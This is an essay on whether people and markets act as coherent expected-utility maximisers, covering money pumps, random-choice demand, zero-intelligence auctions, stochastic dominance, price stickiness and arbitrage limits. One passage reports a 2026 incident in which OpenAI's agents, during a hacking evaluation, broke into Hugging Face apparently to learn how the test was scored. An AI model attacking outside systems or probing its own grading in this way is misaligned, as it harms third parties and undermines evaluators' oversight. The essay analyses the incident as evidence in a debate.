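Suppose someone prefers the safer of two bets but values it at $4 and the riskier one at $6. A trader can sell her the riskier bet for $6, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $4. She ends up with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

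Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people through trades of this kind, and the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. This supports the claim that people correct their inconsistencies when they lose money by them, at least when the losses are immediate and obvious and the same sort of choice is repeated. It doesn't show whether they became more coherent in other decisions, since a person could avoid the loss just by lowering her price for the riskier bet.

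Outside the laboratory, inconsistency may cost people too little for them to notice. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measured how much money a trader could in theory extract from households by exploiting inconsistencies in their food shopping.

Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1 in the first week, and a shopper buys four apples and two pears for $10. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys two apples and four pears, again for $10. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8, so she seems to prefer each basket to the other.

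Let x₁ and x₂ be the two baskets and p₁ and p₂ the prices in each week, so that p₁·x₂ is what the second basket would have cost in the first week. As a share of her spending, the trader's possible profit is

[ (p₁·x₁ − p₁·x₂) + (p₂·x₂ − p₂·x₁) ] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂).

The figure here is (2 + 2)/20, or 20%. If the more expensive fruit had cost $1.10 instead of $2, and the cheaper fruit had still cost $1, the figure for the same two baskets would have been only about 3%. The shopper's choices would have been just as inconsistent, but correcting them would have been worth much less.

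Echenique and colleagues found that inconsistencies were common in the households' purchases but that their cost was generally small. Some may not be mistakes, because a shopper's tastes can change between weeks. Nobody was exploiting these households, so the figures measure what they could have lost. Both studies fit the view that people correct expensive, visible inconsistencies and leave many others alone.

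It is harder to say whether expected-utility theory predicted any of this. In conversations published in 2021, Ngo pressed Yudkowsky for advance predictions that the theory had got right. Yudkowsky has since pointed out that animals mostly behave as if they rank their desires, rather than cycling among them. That is true, but people knew it long before the theory existed, and we can explain it by the fact that animals that waste energy leave fewer offspring.

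A better test would specify the outcomes and the penalty for inconsistency beforehand, and predict how quickly training would reduce the inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models give fewer circular answers, which is consistent with the predicted direction. But nobody had exploited those models' circular answers, so it is not clear that exploitation contributed to the improvement.

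### Whether training supplies the missing premise

The dispute resumed in 2026 in the comments on Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Yudkowsky wrote that Shah's objection missed how the argument works in practice. Developers train AI systems by reinforcement learning in environments that grade later outcomes. A system that goes round in circles gets lower grades, so training changes it. In principle a machine could have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but Yudkowsky thinks training would remove it.

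Another commenter replied that this argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously, for example by acquiring resources whatever its final goal. Shah had claimed only that the second part is not enough by itself. Yudkowsky's point about training is a good argument for the first part, but it is a claim about what developers do, and no theorem about preferences implies it.

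The commenter expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, and notes that developers already train them on tasks where a program checks the final result. So the two agree about what is likely, but disagree about whether it is close enough to inevitable that we can leave the premise unstated. The commenter thinks stating the premise matters because doing so leaves open the possibility of building a capable system that also cares about other things.

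Part of the remaining disagreement was over what "coherence arguments" means, though the prediction about how developers will train agents needs its own evidence under either meaning. A third participant objected that the phrase has always covered a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's point about training. The commenter answered that it normally refers to what follows once an agent is effective at steering towards outcomes, not to predictions about how the agent will be trained.

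Yudkowsky's claim about training is plausible when going in circles lowers the agent's score. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a parcel and loses 1 for each mile it drives. A three-mile detour that ends where it began lowers its score by 3, so training will make the detour less likely. If driving loses no points and the deadline is generous, the detour doesn't affect the score and training may not discourage it. If the robot earns a point every time it passes a lamp-post, training may teach it to keep circling the lamp-post.

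Training therefore favours behaviour that scores well on the developers' measure in the situations that occur during training. This does not necessarily make an agent pursue the outcome itself. The CoinRun network, for example, became good at finishing levels without learning to pursue the coin.

Longer tasks should strengthen the pressure towards consistency. A system won't finish a month-long project if it keeps undoing its own work, so developers will select for consistency over that month. This need not make the system consistent from one project to the next. A builder can efficiently put up a wall for one client and knock down an identical wall for another without having a general preference about walls.

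As an example of what training produces, Yudkowsky cited the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. He argued that agents with arbitrary, conflicting preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to succeed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

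The incident supports Yudkowsky's claim about training, because it is evidence that present training methods can produce agents that pursue an outcome through many steps, including in ways their developers did not intend. It is also consistent with the commenter's reply, since the commenter had accepted that training could make agents care about outcomes. The incident does not show that the agents were expected-utility maximisers in general. An agent could carry out a long plan with incomplete preferences, or while still willing to pay three cents to get its own apple back, as long as it did not defeat its own efforts while the plan lasted.

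## When the outcome would be the same without maximisation

Compulsory insurance made the householder's maximising irrelevant to her finances, because the law left her only one option. Even when people have many options and choose among them carelessly, the result can be the same as if they had maximised. To find out whether it is, we need to specify the result we are interested in and what people would do instead of maximising (the comparison behaviour).

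### Shoppers who choose at random

When the price of something rises, people tend to buy less of it, and economists usually explain this by assuming that people maximise utility. In 1962, Gary Becker showed that shoppers who pick their purchases at random also buy less, on average.

Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, puts the argument into a formula. A shopper spends her whole income I on two goods. She spends a random share α of it on the first good, which has price p, so she buys

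x = αI/p.

Becker assumed that the consumer is equally likely to choose any point on her budget line, which contains every combination of the two goods that costs exactly her income. On average, she then spends half her income on each good. With an income of 100, she buys an average of 50 units of a good when its price is 1 and 25 when its price is 2.

Peck shows that shares need not be spread evenly. If the average share is ᾱ, the average purchase is ᾱI/p, which falls as the price rises. A maximiser with the utility function x^ᾱ · y^(1−ᾱ), where y is the amount of the other good, would buy this amount every time. We therefore can't tell from average purchases whether they come from this maximiser or from a crowd of random shoppers.

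Individual purchases are much less orderly than total demand. If a random shopper draws a new budget share after the price doubles, she has a one in four chance of buying more than before. Peck (2018) describes a spreadsheet exercise in which students can see some shoppers buy more while total demand still falls.

The shoppers would buy less of the first good even if the higher price did not make them poorer. At the new price, the old average basket of 50 units of each good costs 150. If we raise everyone's income to 150 so that they can afford that basket, they buy an average of only 37.5 units of the first good.

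### What the budget does not settle

Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading Becker's result as a claim that random shopping is efficient. Suppose a shopper's utility is the square root of xy, and both goods cost 1. With an income of 100, a maximiser buys 50 of each and gets a utility of 50. A random shopper often buys far too much of one good, and her expected utility is only about 39. A maximiser could get the same utility with an income of 79. So maximising makes no difference to average demand here, but it is worth about a fifth of the shopper's income to her.

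Becker's argument also works only for changes that affect what people can afford, as Econlib points out. If a newspaper reports that a brand of lettuce is contaminated, the brand's price may stay the same for a while. Maximisers will stop buying it at once, but random shoppers will buy as much as before.

Becker considered a second kind of shopper, who sticks as closely as possible to her old purchases when prices change. She too buys less of whatever has become more expensive. But Heslop (2014) notes that her purchases do not follow the Alchian–Allen theorem. According to that theorem, adding the same transport cost to a high-quality product and an ordinary one shifts demand towards the high-quality one, because its relative price falls.

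Suppose good apples cost 2, ordinary apples cost 1, and shoppers have 60 to spend. All the shoppers start with the basket that random choice would give on average. Transport then adds 1 to both prices, and we assume that the habitual shoppers move to the nearest point on the new budget line.

| | Good apples | Ordinary apples | Share of good apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transport cost | 15 | 30 | 33% |
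| Random shoppers afterwards, on average | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Habitual shoppers afterwards | 4.6 | 23.1 | 17% |

Both groups buy fewer apples of each kind, but their mixes change in opposite directions. Purchases fall because the budget is smaller, whatever rule the shoppers follow, while the change in the mix depends on the rule.

This also limits what we can infer about shoppers from falling demand. Friedman and Savage held that the claim that people behave as if they maximise should be judged by its predictions. If we would predict the same result from shoppers who choose at random, a correct prediction is not much evidence for the claim. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used random choice as the alternative to maximisation, and concludes that the as-if defence is "weak" in several ways.

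### Random bidders in an auction

Becker's shoppers respond to prices but do not set them. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) reports the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had therefore not eliminated rationality altogether. Kirzner thought at least some people in a market must act purposefully for prices to reach equilibrium, the level at which buyers want to buy as much as sellers want to sell.

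In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how purposeful traders need to be for a market to be efficient. They replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices and trade when a bid meets an offer. Buyers could not pay more than the value they were assigned for the item, and sellers could not accept less than their assigned cost. With these limits, the market's efficiency was close to 100%, which LiCalzi (2011) describes as similar to that of markets with human traders.

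Efficiency here is the total gain from trade as a percentage of the largest possible gain. The gain from one trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only determines how they share it.

Suppose three buyers value an item at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers have costs of 2, 5 and 7. The largest possible gain is 11, which requires the first two buyers to trade with the first two sellers. If nobody trades at a loss, and trading continues until no profitable trade is left, the total gain is at least 8. These two conditions therefore guarantee an efficiency of at least 73% in this market, however people bid.

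Random bidding usually does better than this minimum. If each buyer's bids are spread evenly between zero and her value, the buyer with a value of 10 bids more than 7 on 30% of her attempts. The buyer with a value of 8 does so on 12.5% of hers, and the buyer with a value of 4 never does. The people who gain most from trading are therefore more likely to trade early.

But to obey the rule, a trader has to know what the item is worth to her and refuse any worse price, which is part of what a maximiser would do. The program enforced this in the experiment, whereas people in an ordinary market have to do it themselves.

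In *Zero is Not Enough* (1997), Cliff and Bruten showed that even in this kind of auction, random bidding can produce average prices far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. They could predict the size of the gap from the probabilities of different bids and offers.

Suppose every buyer in a market values the item at 10, every seller has a cost of 2, and there are more sellers than buyers. The equilibrium price is 2, because at any higher price a seller without a customer would undercut the others. Now suppose we pair each buyer with one seller, and they name random prices until the bid is at least as high as the offer. Bids are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and offers from 2 to 10. Whoever spoke first sets the price, which averages 6. Every buyer still gets an item, so efficiency is 100%, but the sellers get half of the gain instead of none.

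Random bidding can also reduce an individual trader's earnings when it does little harm to the market as a whole. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman started with markets in which every trader used the best of a few simple random strategies. They then used reinforcement learning to search a much larger set of strategies and found some that earned an individual trader more.

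Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, concludes from simulations like these that traders' intelligence affects some market outcomes much more than others. In these examples, it has little effect on total gains but does affect prices and individual profits.

### When a weaker rule gives the same answer

People may also make the same choice as a maximiser because a much weaker principle, avoiding dominated options, is enough to determine it. One option dominates another if it is at least as good however things turn out, and better in at least one case. For example, insurance at a price of 7 dominates the same insurance at 8, so a buyer can choose between them without weighing probabilities.

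Stochastic dominance compares the chances of doing well instead. Option A stochastically dominates option B if, for every amount x,

P(A pays at least x) ≥ P(B pays at least x),

and A's chance is strictly higher for at least one amount. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives the example of two tickets on the toss of a fair coin. One pays $1 on heads and the other pays $2 on tails. The second ticket pays nothing on heads, so it does not dominate the first in the ordinary sense. But both tickets have an even chance of paying at least $1, and only the second can pay $2, so it stochastically dominates.

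All expected-utility maximisers whose utility increases with money prefer a stochastically dominant option, and so does anyone who follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule. When such an option is available, they would all choose it.

Most decisions are harder because no option dominates. If cover costs 7, the householder is certain to finish with 93 if she buys it, and has a 90% chance of finishing with 100 if she doesn't. Buying cover gives her a better chance of having at least 90, but no chance of having 100.

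Tarsney argues that many gambles become stochastically dominant once we include background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about everything else that affects how good the outcome will be. In his main example, a person can do nothing or take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. The gamble saves half a life on average. On its own it does not dominate doing nothing, because it might cause a death.

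Suppose the person cares about the total number of lives that everyone saves, and is very unsure what that total will be. We can pick any target, such as 100. The gamble gets the total to 100 if other people save 98 or 99 and she wins. It brings the total below 100 if other people save exactly 100 and she loses. Since winning and losing are equally likely, the gamble makes it more likely that the total reaches 100 as long as

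P(98) + P(99) > P(100),

where P(n) is the probability that other people save n lives. If the same is true for every other target, the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing.

This condition can fail when a total is much more likely than one slightly below it. If each total is r times as likely as the one before it, the condition holds only if r is less than about 1.62. In a normal distribution, r grows without limit for totals further and further below the average, so the condition eventually fails. Tarsney's argument therefore works only for distributions with thicker tails, in which extreme totals are less rare. He argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the world should have such a distribution, partly because nobody knows how big the universe is.

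### Ordinary gambles and long shots

Tarsney calculates how closely the two rules agree when the person is 95% sure that the background total is within 500 lives of her best estimate. Each gamble in the table has a 50% chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving lives.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success needed for a higher expected number of lives | Chance of success needed for stochastic dominance |
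|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.226% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

For the first gamble, the two rules differ only if the chance of success is within a range about a quarter of a percentage point wide. For the second, the chance of success has to be twelve times as high for the gamble to stochastically dominate the alternative as for it to save more lives in expectation. If that chance is 0.1%, someone who maximises expected lives saved must take the second gamble, while someone who only avoids stochastically dominated options may refuse it.

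Tarsney proposes that rationality requires only that we avoid stochastically dominated options. He sees it as an advantage that this would let us turn down tiny chances of enormous benefits without making us too cautious in ordinary cases. He finds that if background uncertainty spans about a billion lives, an option with much less than a one in a billion chance of success cannot dominate saving one life for certain, however large its payoff. Expected-value maximisation still makes a difference in these extreme cases.

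The agreement in ordinary cases is quite general. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) prove that whenever one gamble has a higher average payoff than another, adding some independent background risk to both would make the first stochastically dominant. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, they construct a suitable risk with a standard deviation of $3,525.

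Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, show how much risk is enough if we fix the shape of its distribution. They measure the riskiness of a gamble X by the positive number R that satisfies

E[e^(−X/R)] = 1,

where E is the average over the gamble's outcomes. For an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, R is about $110. If the background risk has a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked with fairly thick tails, the gamble is dominant once the standard deviation reaches √2 × R, or about $156. With a logistic distribution, the figure is about $200. Someone with $100,000 in a stock-market fund faces a standard deviation of about $1,000 every day.

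The householder's decision is much larger relative to her wealth. Compared with buying cover at 7, going without it gains her 7 with a probability of 90% and loses her 57 with a probability of 10%. For this gamble, R is about 324, so a Laplace background risk would need a standard deviation of about 460, more than four times her wealth, before going without cover was dominant. With less background risk, the choice depends on the shape of her utility function, and her square-root utility can still lead her to buy.

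People often ignore background risk, even when there is enough of it to make accepting a gamble stochastically dominate refusing it. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million. In the survey, 71% refused a hypothetical gamble with an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. A logistic background risk with a standard deviation of about $10,000 would make accepting dominant, and a client with $1 million in a stock-market fund would face that much risk in a day. Mu and colleagues infer that people who refuse such gambles either violate stochastic dominance or judge the gamble in isolation. Avoiding dominated options is a much weaker rule than maximising expected value, but to follow it people still have to consider the gamble together with their other risks.

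The background risk also has to be independent of the gamble. A bet that pays $11 in a boom and loses $10 in a slump is less attractive to someone who may lose her job in the slump, because it makes her worst outcomes worse. We cannot use these results to conclude that she should accept, however uncertain her income is.

### What is left when we add up demand

Random choices can add up to the orderly demand we would expect from a maximiser. A market made up of perfectly consistent maximisers can still behave strangely.

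A baker owns ten loaves and a winemaker owns ten bottles of wine. The baker wants four loaves with every bottle, and the winemaker wants four bottles with every loaf. Neither has any use for extra units of one good without the other. At any given price, each buys or keeps as many complete sets as they can afford. The last column of the table shows the average demand if they instead choose at random in Becker's way.

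| Price of a loaf, in bottles | Loaves the baker wants | Loaves the winemaker wants | Total | Total with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 8.89 | 15 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.89 | 1.67 | 10.56 | 7.5 |

When the price of bread rises, the maximisers want more bread in total. The higher price makes the baker richer, so he keeps more of his own bread, and the winemaker cuts back by less than the baker's increase. At a price of 2, they want more than the ten loaves available, and if the price then rises in response, the shortage remains. The random traders, in contrast, want less bread in total when it costs more.

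In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that such cases are not peculiar to a few examples. Their theorems concern excess demand, the amount people want to have minus the amount that exists. Sonnenschein (1972) showed in *Market Excess Demand Functions* that, within some range of prices, the excess demand for a good can follow any polynomial. Some population of maximisers would therefore produce a curve that rises and falls as often as we like.

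According to Quah, if everyone has continuous preferences and could always be made slightly better off, total excess demand is continuous and satisfies Walras' law, but we can say little else about it. Under Walras' law, the total value of all excess demands is zero, because the things people want to buy cost exactly as much as the things they are willing to give up.

We can say much more if we also know something about people's preferences. The economist S. Abu Turab Rizvi, quoted in Vienneau (2013), notes that the whole economy behaves like one individual if everyone has identical preferences and divides their spending between goods in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor. Rizvi calls this "an extremely special situation".

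Adding up demand removes most of the restrictions that maximisation places on behaviour, so an economist who knows only that everyone maximises can predict very little about the market. But the market could still change if people stopped maximising. At a price of 2, for example, the baker and the winemaker want 10.56 loaves if they maximise and 7.5 on average if they choose at random.

### Small private losses with large effects

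In 1985, the economists Akerlof and Yellen showed that the amount people lose by failing to maximise can be a badly misleading measure of how much maximising matters. Near an optimum, a person who makes an error of size e loses an amount proportional to e², but the error can change the collective result by an amount proportional to e.

The private cost is small because the top of a hill is nearly flat. Suppose a firm with no production costs sells 100 − p units at a price of p. Its profit is p(100 − p), which is highest at a price of 50. If it charges 50 + e instead, its profit is

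(50 + e)(50 − e) = 2,500 − e²,

while its sales fall from 50 to 50 − e. The last column of the table shows how much its customers lose, measured by the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay.

| Overcharge | Profit lost | Sales lost | Customers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.04%) | 1 (2%) | 49.5 |
| 5 | 25 (1%) | 5 (10%) | 237.5 |
| 10 | 100 (4%) | 10 (20%) | 450 |

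A firm that overcharges by 5 loses only 1% of its profit, but it sells 10% less and its customers lose more than nine times as much as it does.

Akerlof and Yellen used this to explain how changes in the money supply could affect business activity even when everyone expects them. Suppose the money supply falls by 10%. If every firm cut its price by 10%, sales would stay the same. A firm like the one above that keeps its price unchanged is in effect charging 55.6 instead of 50, and loses about 1.2% of its profit and 11% of its sales. If half of all firms kept their prices unchanged, total sales would fall by more than 5%, before counting any knock-on effects.

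*Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* reaches a similar conclusion about competitive firms that hire more workers and produce more whenever demand rises. In a fully classical economy, prices would adjust and output would not change, but if some firms follow this nearly optimal rule, changes in demand also change total output.

These effects depend on people making errors in the same direction. Suppose a thousand firms each charge 5 too much or 5 too little, independently and with equal probability. Each loses 25 in profit, but their errors largely cancel, and average sales per firm typically change by only about 0.16 units. If they all charge 5 too much, each still loses 25, but total sales fall by 10%. The private losses are the same in both cases, so we can't infer the change in total sales from them.

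Likewise, we can't infer from the households' small losses from inconsistent food shopping how much total food sales would change if everyone shopped consistently. Small losses also give people little reason to correct their mistakes, so a mistake with a large effect on everyone else can last a long time.

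## When a few maximisers decide the outcome for a group

When the money supply falls and some firms leave their prices too high, average prices depend on how the profit-maximising firms respond. If they undercut the others, average prices move closer to the level they would have reached had every firm maximised. If keeping their own prices high is more profitable, the maximising firms also charge more than they would have if every firm had maximised.

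Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, studied groups whose members differ in how well they form expectations. The better forecasters' influence depends on how each person's best choice changes with others' choices.

Choices are strategic substitutes if each person's best response to others doing more is to do less. For example, a potato farmer who expects her neighbours to have a big harvest should plant fewer potatoes, because the price will be low. Choices are strategic complements if the best response is to do more too. A shop, for instance, can usually charge more when its rivals do.

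### How much of an error remains

Suppose there is one amount that everyone would choose if they all maximised and expected each other to. This is the equilibrium. Now suppose that only a share s of a large group maximises, and the rest choose d too much. The average is then too high by some amount x. The maximisers predict this correctly, and their best response is to choose bx more than the equilibrium amount. The slope b is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. The average error is the weighted sum of the two groups' errors, x = s·bx + (1 − s)d, and solving for x gives

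x = (1 − s)d / (1 − sb).

For example, if every firm should cut its price from 120 to 100 but half leave it at 120, then s is one half and d is 20.

| | Complements (b = 0.8) | No response (b = 0) | Substitutes (b = −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price that maximisers charge | 113.3 | 100 | 94.3 |
| Average price | 116.7 | 110 | 107.1 |
| Share of the error that remains | 83% | 50% | 36% |

With complements, the maximisers partly imitate the firms that made the mistake, so when half of the firms make it, the error is 83% of what it would be if all of them did. With substitutes, the maximisers partly compensate for the mistake, and the error is 36% of that size.

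Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, asked whether sophisticated or naive people have the disproportionate effect when choices are complements. In the formula, naive people do, because the fraction of the error that remains is larger than their share of the group whenever b is positive. As b approaches 1, a very small minority can preserve much of the error. If b is 0.99, half of the error can remain when one firm in a hundred keeps its old price.

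How much the maximisers change the average price depends on what they would otherwise have done. If they would have left their prices at 120 like everyone else, their maximising lowers the average by 3.3 with complements and by 12.9 with substitutes. But if they would have charged 100, out of habit or because they wrongly believed that every other firm would, the average would have been 110. Their maximising then raises it by 6.7 with complements, taking it further from the equilibrium.

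### An experiment on falling prices

Fehr and Tyran (2000), in *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, tested how people adjust their prices after a fall in the money supply that everyone knows about. In groups of four, each person chose a whole-number price from 1 to 30 every round. A player's real payoff depended on her own price, the average price of the other three, and the money supply. The prices were complements, so a player who expected the others to charge more generally did best by charging more herself.

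After 20 rounds, Fehr and Tyran cut the money supply from 42 to 14, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6. The players got new payoff tables and time to study them, then set prices for another 20 rounds. Changing a price cost nothing. No other set of prices could give all the players as much as the equilibrium did, so they had no reason to keep prices high together. Fehr and Tyran designed the payoffs this way because players in their pilot experiments had stayed away from the equilibrium in the hope of a joint gain.

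The experiment had four versions. The tables showed either real payoffs or nominal payoffs, which were the real payoffs multiplied by the other players' average price. The other three players were either people or computers that always made their best response. Each person who faced computers received a list of the computers' responses to every price she could choose, and played 10 rounds before the change and 10 after.

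The nominal tables could mislead players through money illusion, which means deciding differently when the same situation is stated in money instead of in real terms. Suppose a player gets a real payoff of 20 both before and after the change. Her table shows 360 if the others charge an average of 18, and 120 if they charge an average of 6. She has to divide by the others' average price to see that she has lost nothing. If she treats the larger number as the better payoff, she will be reluctant to cut her price.

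When people played each other using nominal payoff tables, prices stayed too high for a long time. Prices fell much more readily with real payoff tables. Money illusion had only a small effect on people who played against computers, so mistakes in individual optimisation could not explain most of the delay. Fehr and Tyran attribute the rest to players cutting their prices slowly because they expected others to do the same.

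A player may therefore be maximising both when she cuts her price at once against computers and when she cuts it slowly against people. If she expects the others to charge 12, the equilibrium price is not her best choice. An observer who saw only that she charged more than the equilibrium price could not tell whether she had misread her table or had correctly predicted that other people would misread theirs.

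Fehr and Tyran also ran the experiment with an increase in the money supply and found much less delay. This fits their explanation, because a player who mistakes nominal payoffs for real ones has no reason to resist a change that makes the numbers in her table larger.

Prices can get stuck without money illusion. In *Price Stickiness and Strategic Uncertainty*, Funaki, Kawamura and colleagues (2023) removed the distinction between real and nominal payoffs, and their players did not have to work out the best response to the other players' prices. Prices still stayed too high when they were complements and an announced change lowered the equilibrium. Apparently, doubt about what the other players will do can be enough to make prices stick.

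In *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, Fehr and Tyran (2005) argue that whether markets correct or offset the odd behaviour of individuals, as many economists assume they do, depends on whether choices are complements or substitutes. In laboratory experiments, prices and expectations adjust quickly with substitutes and slowly with complements.

Part of that difference may come from how the payoff tables look. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment on Nominal Price Inertia* (2018) describes experiments in which changing which table entries stood out reduced the difference in initial price movement by 59%. The rest seemed to arise because players saw fewer strategies as worth considering when prices were substitutes. This mechanism differs from the one in the formula, which assumes that the maximisers already know their best response.

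### Guessing games and selfish minorities

In one guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If all the players maximise and expect each other to, they all name 0. But suppose half of a large group names 50 without much thought. The formula, with b equal to two-thirds and d equal to 50, gives an average of 37.5, so the maximisers should name 25, and a player who names 0 loses to them.

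When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran this game in the 1990s, first guesses averaged about 37. A player who wanted to win therefore had to predict how the others would think, rather than assume that they were maximising. The average doesn't show that half of her players were maximisers, since many other mixtures of players would produce the same number.

In their 2006 review of such evidence, *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, Camerer and Fehr ask when a group reaches the outcome that purely rational and selfish people would produce. They conclude that this depends on the incentives that each kind of person creates for the others. A selfish minority can cause cooperation to collapse if it gives the majority a reason to act selfishly too, and a minority that cares about others can sustain cooperation in a mostly selfish group.

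Suppose ten people each have £10 every round and can pay any of it into a fund. The organiser doubles the fund and divides it equally among all ten. Nine people pay in £10 in the first round, and in each later round they pay the previous round's average payment. The tenth is selfish and never pays anything. The average payment falls by a tenth each round, to about £3.50 after ten rounds and about £1.20 after twenty.

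Now suppose that one of the nine will fine anyone who pays less than £10, and the fine is £9. The selfish man gets back £2 of every £10 he pays in, so refusing to pay would save him £8 but bring a £9 fine. He therefore pays. One person's willingness to punish keeps the average payment at £10.

Everyone in this example could be maximising expected utility, with the nine valuing fairness and the selfish man valuing only money. "Economic Man" combines a claim about how people choose with a claim about what they want. Here the selfish man decides the outcome because he wants something different from the others.

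### Arbitrage

Financial markets seem to be the best example of a few maximisers deciding the outcome for a group. An arbitrageur buys something where it is cheap and sells the same thing, or something very similar, where it is expensive. The further other traders push a price below what the asset is worth, the more he wants to buy, so his purchases are extreme strategic substitutes for theirs. If b is −1,000 in the formula, only 9% of the error remains when maximisers make up 1% of the group.

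This assumes that the maximisers can afford to respond so strongly. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, illustrate the problem with two contracts to deliver the same German government bonds on the same day. One trades in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. (They treat the two contracts as identical for the sake of the example, though the real ones differed slightly.)

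The arbitrageur buys in London and sells in Frankfurt. The exchanges require deposits of DM3,000 and DM3,500, so he needs DM6,500 to start. If both prices soon move to DM242,500, he collects DM2,500 from each exchange. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, he has to pay in another DM5,000 at once. Someone with only DM10,000 could not pay, and would have to close his position and lose half his money, even though he was right that the prices must eventually meet.

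Millions of tiny arbitrageurs would not face this problem, because each would risk very little. Shleifer and Vishny reply that small investors usually lack the knowledge arbitrage requires. The few specialists who have it trade mostly with other people's money. Their clients often cannot understand the strategy and see only whether it has made or lost money.

Shleifer and Vishny build a model of this. In a numerical version, there is one unit of an asset that will certainly be worth 100 at the end of the year. Arbitrageurs know this, but pessimistic traders will spend only 60 on it in spring. The arbitrageurs invest all of the 20 they manage, which brings total spending, and so the price, to 80. By summer the pessimists will spend only 50. The price falls, the arbitrageurs lose money, and their investors react.

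| What investors do after the loss | Funds the arbitrageurs have left | Summer price |
|---|---|---|
| Replace everything lost | 20 | 70 |
| Neither add nor withdraw money | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| Withdraw 1 for every 1 lost | 10 | 60 |
| Withdraw 2 for every 1 lost, until nothing is left | 0 | 50 |

In the last row, the summer price is what it would have been without the arbitrageurs. Anyone who could still buy at 50 would be certain to double her money by the end of the year. The arbitrageurs know this, but they have nothing left to invest. If they foresee the danger in spring, they may hold some money back, which would leave the spring price further from 100 too.

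The investors cannot tell whether a loss came from bad luck or bad judgement, so it is reasonable for them to withdraw money from an arbitrageur who has just lost some. Shleifer and Vishny assume that both the arbitrageurs and their investors are fully rational. In this model, more maximising by the investors can therefore leave the price further from the asset's value. If the investors had left their money in place until December, the summer price would have been 66.7 instead of 50.

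### Whether competition selects maximisers

Even if a small group of maximisers cannot correct prices today, they might take over in the long run, as people who choose badly lose their money. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that firms that make profits survive competition, whether or not they tried to maximise those profits. Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms would be unlikely to survive for long unless they behaved as if they were maximising their returns.

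A repeated bet shows what competition of this kind would favour. A gambler starts with 100 and has a 60% chance of winning each round. If she wins, she gains as much as she staked, and if she loses, she loses her stake. Suppose she always stakes the same fraction f of her wealth. Each win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds she wins about 60% of the time, so the logarithm of her wealth grows at an average rate of

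g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

per round. This is largest when f is 0.2.

| Share of wealth staked | Long-run growth per round | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Expected wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 450 | 724 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 749 | 5,050 |
| 38.5% | 0.1% | 111 | 165,000 |
| 50% | −3.3% | 3.3 | 1.4 million |
| 100% | Ruined by the first loss | 0 | 8.3 billion |

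Someone who maximises expected money stakes everything in every round. His expected wealth is enormous only because he has a chance of about one in 15 billion trillion of winning all 100 rounds. Otherwise he ends with nothing. In a population of gamblers, everyone who bet this way would soon be broke, even though they were coherent maximisers with accurate beliefs.

The gambler who stakes 20% maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. The householder, whose utility is the square root of wealth, would stake 38.5%, and at that stake wealth barely grows. So these bets favour people with logarithmic utility and anyone who bets as they would, such as a man who stakes a fifth of his money each time because he was told to.

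How fast wealth grows also depends on beliefs. A gambler with logarithmic utility who thinks the chance of winning is 75% will stake half her wealth and shrink it by about 3% a round. Mistakes can also cancel out. If the householder wrongly believes that she has only a 55% chance of winning, she will stake about 20% of her wealth. It will then grow as fast as the wealth of a gambler with logarithmic utility and the right belief, and faster than it would if somebody corrected her.

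The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved in 1992 that, among investors who all save the same share of their wealth, those who have correct beliefs and maximise the expected logarithm of their returns eventually hold almost all the wealth. But if nobody follows that rule, the investors who come to dominate need not be the ones with the most accurate beliefs.

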